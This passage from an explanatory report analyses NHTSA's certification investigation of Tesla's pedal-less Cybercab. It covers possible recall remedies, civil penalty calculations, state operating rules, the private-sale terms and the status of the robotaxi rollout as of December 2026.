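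A second objection would be that a car built and used in Austin never enters interstate commerce, which the statute defines as commerce between states or through another state. This argument is clever for a small local fleet, but it would be of little use to a company that wants to operate nationwide, and it would fail for any Cybercab that Tesla sent to another state.

A manufacturer that accepts that its vehicles are noncompliant can ask NHTSA to excuse it from a recall by arguing that the failure is inconsequential to safety. Tesla has done this before for about 6,025 Model 3 and Model Y cars that might have had a rear light about 7% too bright, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Tesla argued that most drivers cannot see a difference in brightness of 25% or less.

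A petition about the Cybercab would have to argue that a missing brake pedal is inconsequential because nobody drives the car. That is a much larger claim than arguing that a slightly overbright light is inconsequential. NHTSA might still be sympathetic, because it has proposed dropping the pedal requirement for such cars.

Winning the petition would do little for Tesla's business. NHTSA says in the same notice that it can excuse a manufacturer only from notifying owners and providing a remedy. The exemption covers only vehicles that had left the manufacturer's control by the time the manufacturer determined they were noncompliant. It would therefore not cover Tesla's own robotaxis or let Tesla sell more noncompliant cars.

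The process is also slow. Tesla filed the petition about the lights in August 2024, and NHTSA didn't publish a notice of receipt until November 2025.

### What a recall could require

In a recall, the manufacturer can choose to repair the vehicle, replace it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refund the price minus depreciation. If it chooses repair but does not finish within a reasonable time, it must offer a replacement or a refund.

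Tesla often repairs its cars with software updates. In one recall recorded by NHTSA (2025), it used a free update to fix parking lights that were too bright to meet the lighting standard. Software might solve some of the Cybercab's possible problems, for example by adding a touchscreen button that cancels the turn signals, but it cannot add a brake pedal or a mirror.

Tesla might be able to repair the brake noncompliance by adding a working brake pedal but no steering wheel or accelerator. Fitting the pedal may be feasible, since Tesla presumably has a working design from its test variants.

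The result would be an odd car in which a passenger could brake but not steer. A steering wheel and pedals would make it less odd, but WardsAuto points out that they would take up significant cabin space and might confuse people about whether to intervene. The controls would also require the airbag and steering column changes Tesla made in its test cars.

A replacement would not be simple either. An identical Cybercab would lack the same pedal, so Tesla would have to offer something like a Model Y and persuade NHTSA that it was reasonably equivalent. For the first private buyers, the most practical remedy is probably a refund of most of the $29,990 price.

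Refunds would make no difference for Tesla's own fleet, because Tesla would be paying itself. It would have to repair those cars or stop using them, unless it successfully argued that the ban covers only a car's first trip. A recall would therefore hurt Tesla more through lost service than through payments to customers, at least while it has delivered few cars.

### Penalties for noncompliant cars

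The maximum civil penalty is $27,874 per violation, and each vehicle counts as a separate violation. The cap for a related series of violations is $139,356,994. The Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024) set these amounts, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed them in August 2026.

Agencies normally raise these amounts every year for inflation, but they did not in 2026. STARS Hazmat's *PHMSA Civil Penalty Amounts Will Not Increase for 2026* (2026) explains that a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price index, and that the law provides no other way to calculate the increase.

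NHTSA estimated that its investigation covers 1,000 Cybercabs. At one violation per car, the maximum penalty would be $27.9 million, a fifth of the cap.

| Noncompliant cars | Maximum penalty | Average per car |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | $1.25 million | $27,874 |
| 1,000 | $27.9 million | $27,874 |
| 5,000 | $139.4 million (cap) | $27,871 |
| 125,000 | $139.4 million (cap) | $1,115 |

The smallest figure in the table is the number of Cybercabs in Texas records around the time of the launch, according to Gear Live's *Tesla Said the Cybercab Is Legal. NHTSA Wants to See the Homework* (2026). This number matters because Tesla could say that a car it has built for its own service, but not yet put on the road, has not been sold or introduced into commerce. NHTSA could then count far fewer than 1,000 violations.

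The government might also count two violations per car, one for putting a noncompliant vehicle on the road and another for issuing a false certificate. That would raise the maximum penalty for 1,000 cars to $55.7 million, and the total would reach the cap at about 2,500 cars. A court might not accept the double counting.

The penalty could be severe for a small fleet, because the maximum per car is 93% of the Cybercab's price. It is much less of a deterrent for a large fleet, because the total is capped. Tesla told shareholders in July that its Austin factory could build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, WardsAuto reported. If 125,000 noncompliant cars counted as one related series, the cap would work out to $1,115 per car, which a company might treat as a cost of doing business. An injunction would be a greater threat to Tesla's plans.

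NHTSA would also be unlikely to get the maximum penalty. The law requires it to consider, among other things, the risk of injury, whether anyone was hurt, and whether the company knew its obligations. No crash prompted the audit, as Gear Live noted, which favors Tesla. NHTSA's earlier dealings with Google and Zoox count against Tesla because they bear on whether it knew its obligations.

Tesla also has a defense if it can show that, despite reasonable care, it had no reason to know the cars were noncompliant. If NHTSA formally found the Cybercab noncompliant, this would be much harder to show for new cars. Even without a fine, such a finding would therefore increase Tesla's legal risk if it kept putting Cybercabs on the road.

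### Penalties for a false or incomplete answer

The penalty of up to $139 million that Lambert reported is for failing to answer the special order fully and truthfully. Tesla could owe it even if the Cybercab meets every standard, and a complete and honest answer would not protect Tesla from separate penalties for noncompliant cars.

The maximum penalty for failing to answer is also $27,874, but according to the eCFR, it applies per violation per day instead of per vehicle. A single omission would take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to reach the $139 million cap. If Tesla had ignored all 21 requests and each counted separately, it would have reached the cap in about eight months. Since Tesla did reply, the cap is a poor guide to what it is likely to pay.

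A deliberate lie would be more serious, because individuals can face up to five years in prison under the general federal law against false statements. There is no public evidence that anyone at Tesla gave NHTSA a false answer.

### Whether a later rule would cure existing cars

If NHTSA drops the foot-brake requirement for cars without manual controls, Cybercabs built before the change will probably remain noncompliant, because a car must meet the standards in force on the date it was made. NHTSA could let companies use the new rule as soon as it is published, but that would help only with cars built from then on. Agencies generally cannot make a rule retroactive unless Congress has clearly allowed it.

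But the change would make a recall much harder to justify, because NHTSA would be asking Tesla to install pedals in older Cybercabs while identical new ones left the factory without them. NHTSA could avoid this by granting a petition for customer-owned cars. For Tesla's own fleet, it could use the July interim rule that allows exemptions for existing vehicles, if Tesla applied and stayed within the annual limit.

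NHTSA could also take no action on the older cars. Agencies have wide discretion over which violations to pursue, and a court would be unlikely to force NHTSA to act. The cars would still be noncompliant, which might matter to a later administration, an insurer or someone suing after a crash.

### Whether NHTSA should wait for its own rules

Axios noted that Tesla and the Trump administration both want to remove regulatory barriers to driverless cars. A court case about the brake pedal would concern a requirement that neither wants to keep. If it took as long as the Zoox dispute, it could easily outlast the rulemaking.

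Waiting would probably do little direct harm to safety as far as the pedal is concerned. The Cybercab's driving software is a more likely source of danger, and NHTSA can investigate it under its separate power over safety defects. The agency is already reviewing a petition about speeding in school zones, and engineers who spend months on the pedal question have less time for this work.

But the fleet may grow quickly in the meantime. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October that the company was trying to get the regulatory approvals to deploy Cybercabs as fast as it could build them, and that manufacturing would not be much of a challenge. Every car Tesla builds before the rules change may be permanently noncompliant, and some will soon belong to customers. If NHTSA eventually acts, the recall will cover more cars because of the delay.

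The rulemaking might also take longer than NHTSA hopes. The brake proposal is only one part of what Tesla needs, and opponents could challenge a final rule in court. If it does take longer, NHTSA would have allowed a large fleet onto the road in anticipation of a change that had not taken effect.

Waiting is unfair to Zoox too, because that company accepted the conditions of an exemption in order to operate legally.

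NHTSA has options between waiting and seeking the largest possible fine. It could decide now whether the foot-brake requirement applies, which is mostly a question of law that it has answered before, and postpone any decision about penalties. If it found that the requirement applies, it could offer Tesla an exemption for the existing cars in return for a limit on new ones until the rules change. There is a fairly good case for waiting to punish Tesla for 1,000 cars, but a much weaker one for letting it add tens of thousands more without knowing whether they are legal.

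## What happened to the robotaxi service and the sales plan

Tesla kept expanding the Cybercab service while NHTSA investigated. By December 6, 2026, three months after the launch, Cybercabs were carrying passengers in Dallas as well as Austin, and Tesla had announced a starting date for Miami. It had also opened orders to private buyers, though none appears to have received a car.

### Cities

Most of Tesla's robotaxis are still Model Ys, and some carry a human safety monitor. Model Ys don't raise the question of missing controls because they have a steering wheel and pedals, so news that Tesla has started a robotaxi service somewhere often has nothing to do with the Cybercab's certification.

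| Place | Model Y robotaxis | Cybercabs |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Since 2025 | Since September 3, 2026 |
| Dallas | Since spring 2026 | Since November 2026 |
| Miami | Since July 3, 2026 | Planned for December 10, 2026 |
| Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Orlando, Tampa | Yes | No date announced |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Yes, with human drivers | No date announced |

In October Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that Cybercabs were coming to Dallas "soon", according to CultureMap Dallas' *Tesla’s driverless Cybercabs are preparing to hit the roads in Dallas* (2026). On an earnings call later that month, he said they would arrive in November. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* reported on November 19 that the rollout had begun.

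Florida had no Cybercab service by December 6. Tesla opened its Miami robotaxi service with Model Ys in July (The News International, *Tesla launches 'Robotaxi' Service in Miami, expanding beyond Texas*, 2026), two months before the Cybercab carried its first paying passenger anywhere. The service covered only a small section of the city (Chen, *Tesla expands robotaxi service to small section of Miami*, 2026). Orlando and Tampa followed, also with Model Ys. On December 2, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla planned to bring the Cybercab to Miami on December 10.

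Elon Musk told shareholders on December 3 that Las Vegas and Arizona would come next, according to 刘 (2026) in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*. He gave no dates for either.

### How many Cybercabs there are

Tesla does not appear to have published how many Cybercabs are in passenger service. Musk sent out dozens on launch day, and Texas records listed 45 around then. In late October, Claims Journal still called the Austin fleet small. Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* put total production at a few hundred cars, built for development. Some of those were presumably test cars, so the number carrying passengers in October was probably lower.

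These figures are hard to reconcile with the 1,000 Cybercabs in NHTSA's certification investigation. In October, when NHTSA opened its review of alleged speeding in school zones, it again estimated 1,000 vehicles, but that total covered both 2026 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis. If Tesla had 1,000 Cybercabs, the combined figure should have been higher. NHTSA most likely used a round number or counted cars that Tesla expected to build. If so, the maximum penalty for the cars on the road in September would be well below $27.9 million, the maximum for 1,000 violations.

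Tesla's mileage figure doesn't help much either. The company announced on December 2 that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, but it didn't break the total down by model. Kothari said it was also unclear whether the total included supervised driving or testing before paid rides began. Waymo has driven more than 200 million autonomous miles.

Musk eventually wants two million Cybercabs in the United States, a number much larger than Tesla's present fleet. Kothari is somewhat skeptical of that figure because of Tesla's record on big promises. According to *马斯克重磅表态：特斯拉80%收入将来自机器人* (肖, 2026), Tesla is aiming for a production line that completes a Cybercab every ten seconds. Running nonstop, that line would make about 3.2 million cars a year. But Musk spent much of the December meeting explaining what Tesla could not yet build, citing slow increases in factory output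 and shortages of parts and chips. He was talking about the whole company, including its humanoid robots.

### Permission from the states

NHTSA regulates how companies build cars, while the states largely decide who may operate them on their roads. Texas and Florida have fewer regulatory obstacles than other states, and Kothari says this is why Tesla has concentrated its service there.

Under Senate Bill 2807, which Texas passed in 2025, a company needs authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers commercially without a human driver. The company must certify, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic law and that the driving system complies with federal law and the applicable federal safety standards. The cars do not have to pass a state driving test. Texas also licenses ride-hailing companies, and Tesla obtained that license in 2025.

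Driverless cars do not need a special permit in Florida, but state law requires autonomous vehicles registered there to meet the applicable federal standards.

Both states therefore rely partly on the claim NHTSA is investigating. Neither appears to have questioned it, and state officials would have little reason to while NHTSA is undecided. If NHTSA concluded that the Cybercab fails the brake standard, Texas would have grounds to reconsider Tesla's authorization and could do so without waiting for a federal court.

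California is harder for Tesla because the state's rules mean its Model Ys in the San Francisco Bay Area operate with drivers. The passenger version of the Cybercab could not operate this way because it has no steering wheel or pedals.

### The October 21 earnings call

Nine days before Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due, its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told financial analysts that the company was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. He said Tesla would "start small this year" and deliver more as it learned about delivering, owning and managing driverless cars "in customer hands". Until then, every Cybercab built at the Texas factory was going into Tesla's own fleet.

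Musk then lowered expectations about private ownership. He said that Tesla would own the "vast majority" of Cybercabs and sell rides in them, and that customers who wanted to own a car would mostly choose other models. Hogan thought this was quite different from the plan Musk had promoted for years, in which owners would earn money by using their cars as taxis.

Tesla has not entirely dropped that plan. Executives also said on the call that they expected some customers' vehicles to join the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027, according to 观点新媒体's *特斯拉高管：Cybercab下月在达拉斯推出 年底前拟交付客户* (2026), a short item on Sina's car news site. It is unclear from the item whether they meant Cybercabs or other Teslas.

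The remark most relevant to the investigation came from Elluswamy, who said the "key thing" was to have all the regulatory approvals to deploy Cybercabs as fast as Tesla could produce them. This is slightly strange, because Tesla certifies the car itself and the United States has no federal approval for it to obtain. He may have meant permits in new states, or approval in countries that require it before sale. He may also have meant that Tesla wanted NHTSA to accept the certification, or to finish changing its rules, before the company built large numbers of cars. If so, regulation was affecting how fast Tesla planned to expand, but his meaning isn't clear from the quoted words.

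### Price and first-year cost

Tesla opened orders for the Cybercab on November 13, two weeks after it answered NHTSA. TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* describes the offer as invitation-only. Tesla announced the offer on the X account of its robotaxi service, with screenshots of the order page and the email to buyers.

The car costs $29,990 before taxes, and a buyer pays a non-refundable deposit of $1,000 to reserve a place in production. The car will not operate without a subscription of $299 a month. Tesla includes the first month in the purchase price, so a buyer pays for 11 more in the first year:

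- Car, including the first month: $29,990
- Eleven further months at $299: $3,289
- Total for the first year: $33,279

This assumes the deposit counts toward the price, as car deposits usually do, and excludes taxes, insurance and electricity. Subscription fees would cost $3,588 in each later year at the current rate, and Potter calculated a total of about $65,600 over ten years.

Besides software, the subscription covers connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires and windshield replacements, according to *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026). Musk still thinks the fee is too high, according to *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

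The car works only inside the areas that Tesla's robotaxi service covers, which are parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida. It will not take an owner from Austin to Dallas unless Tesla connects the two areas. Tesla planned the first deliveries for Austin in December.

Tesla is also looking for larger customers. Teslarati reports that businesses can fill in a form to register interest in buying Cybercabs as fleet vehicles, and a Tesla representative then contacts them. If Tesla sold Cybercabs to another taxi company, the certification problem would also affect a business that had no part in certifying them.

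### What an owner may do with the car

Tesla's initial sales agreements, which Muller obtained, give the company unusual control over a car it has sold. An owner may not sell or transfer a Cybercab without Tesla's permission. Breaking this rule brings a penalty of at least $50,000, well above the price of the car, and Tesla can disable the vehicle remotely. Owners generally may not lend the car unless they ride along, though Tesla can allow exceptions through its app.

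Owners also need Tesla's authorization to earn money from ride-hailing or deliveries. In *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To Private Buyers, With Prices Starting At $29,990*, Anderson (2026) relays a stricter account from the news site Electrek, that owners cannot rent the car out for ride-hailing or add it to Tesla's fleet at all. The two accounts are consistent for now if Tesla is not yet authorizing anyone. 肖 reported that at the December meeting Musk still compared the eventual fleet to a combination of Uber and Airbnb, with owners choosing when their cars take part.

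Tesla may change the supported areas, and it may suspend the driving software if the owner violates the agreement. Either could leave the owner unable to use the car, because a Cybercab, unlike an ordinary car, has no steering wheel for driving it manually.

The published accounts of the terms do not mention a recall or a ruling that the Cybercab violates a federal standard. Federal law still gives buyers some protection, because Tesla cannot use a sales contract to escape its duty to remedy a noncompliant car. But a refund probably would not cover subscription fees or insurance.

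A buyer has less protection if NHTSA persuades Tesla to suspend the cars before there is a remedy. Even if the customer could legally keep using the car, Tesla could shrink the service area or switch off the software. Buyers may want to ask whether they would still owe $299 a month during a suspension, and whether Tesla would refund their $1,000 deposit if a ruling prevented delivery. Under ordinary contract law, a seller who cannot deliver usually has to return a deposit, but a written promise would be better.

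Tesla requires owners to buy their own insurance, even though its software does all the driving. Muller found it unclear which insurers would offer coverage or how they would divide liability with Tesla after a crash. The unresolved certification is another concern for insurers.

The restrictions would also help Tesla manage a recall, since the company would know where each car was and who owned it, but it probably imposed them for another reason. Tesla included a similar $50,000 resale penalty in early contracts for the Cybertruck, which has a steering wheel and pedals, apparently to stop speculators from reselling scarce vehicles.

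### No reported deliveries by December 6

At the shareholder meeting, Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs in December, with sales growing in 2027. Levin wrote in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that these would be the first self-driving vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals sold to the public. There is no public report of a customer receiving one by December 6.

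Musk said the wait was because Tesla had not finished the software owners need to avoid having a car get stuck somewhere and being "unable to rescue it". He expected the software in a week or two, which would mean between December 10 and 17. Tesla has staff who remotely move stuck cars in its own fleet, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla evidently wants private owners to be able to do at least some of this themselves.

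If this software lets the owner steer and stop the car from the touchscreen, even at walking pace, it may count as a manual control, and the Cybercab may still need a foot brake even if NHTSA adopts its proposed change. Tesla answered NHTSA's question about touchscreen controls on October 30, before it finished the software, and may need to tell the agency about any new function.

### The school-zone petition

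NHTSA is separately reviewing a petition, received on September 23, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones while the automated driving system is engaged. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. On October 9, NHTSA opened file DP26010 to decide whether the allegation merits an investigation.

There is little evidence so far. NHTSA counted four reports, three of them social media posts included in the petition, and recorded no crashes or injuries. Opening the file was routine, since the agency has to evaluate a petition before granting or denying it. The law gives NHTSA 120 days from filing to decide, which would be January 21, 2027, though the agency has often missed this deadline. It will begin an investigation if it grants the petition and must publish its reasons if it doesn't.

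Speeding past a school is dangerous whether or not a car has pedals, and the petition covers Model Ys, which do. The federal safety standards in the certification dispute govern equipment and its performance, and don't require driving software to slow down near a school. NHTSA would treat a proven pattern of speeding as a possible safety defect, which can require a recall even if the car meets every standard. Tesla could probably correct the speeding with a software update.

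For the same reason, neither the petition nor other complaints about the driving can settle the certification dispute. Anderson mentions a newspaper column by the British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson, who wrote that a Cybercab had "seemingly" gone through red lights and failed to drop him off in the right place. If that happened, it is a reason to examine the software, perhaps more urgently than the lack of a pedal.

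The petition could still affect the Cybercab. If NHTSA found a defect, Tesla might have to restrict its robotaxis until it fixed the software, and outsiders might wrongly blame the certification investigation for the interruption.

### What the investigation has changed

No reported change in the Cybercab's schedule can be clearly tied to the investigation. Tesla met its November target for Dallas, and it opened orders while NHTSA was considering Tesla's answers. This suggests that Tesla did not see the investigation as a reason to delay sales.

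The small number of customer cars has other explanations. Moravy said in October that Tesla wanted to learn from the first deliveries, and Potter describes them as a pilot in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. The unfinished software is a more concrete reason, and it would have delayed deliveries even if NHTSA had never opened an investigation. A careful company might also limit sales for fear of a recall, but nobody at Tesla has said so publicly, and executives would have good reason not to.

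The theory that Tesla is avoiding NHTSA does not explain well why it decided to keep most of the cars. The ban on noncompliant cars may restrict Tesla's own fleet more than cars that customers have already bought, so keeping them does not reduce the legal risk. Hogan offers a commercial explanation, which is that a company with a dedicated fleet can charge, clean and maintain robotaxis and match them to demand more easily than individual owners can.

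The limited spread of the service is harder to explain. By early December Tesla had robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida but Cybercabs in only two of them. The investigation might be part of the reason, especially if Elluswamy was thinking of NHTSA when he spoke about approvals. But the pace looks much like what Tesla described to the agency at the launch, when it said it would add vehicles and locations gradually, and a few hundred cars would be thinly spread across eight cities.

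Tesla might have moved faster without the investigation. Once Tesla has enough Cybercabs for all eight cities and software that private owners can use, regulatory risk will be a more convincing explanation if the company still holds back in places where it already has permission to operate.

Kothari reports that Tesla also intends to add a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals to its robotaxi fleet. Unless NHTSA changes its rules first, Tesla will again need either to get an exemption or to certify that the car meets the standards despite having no brake pedal.
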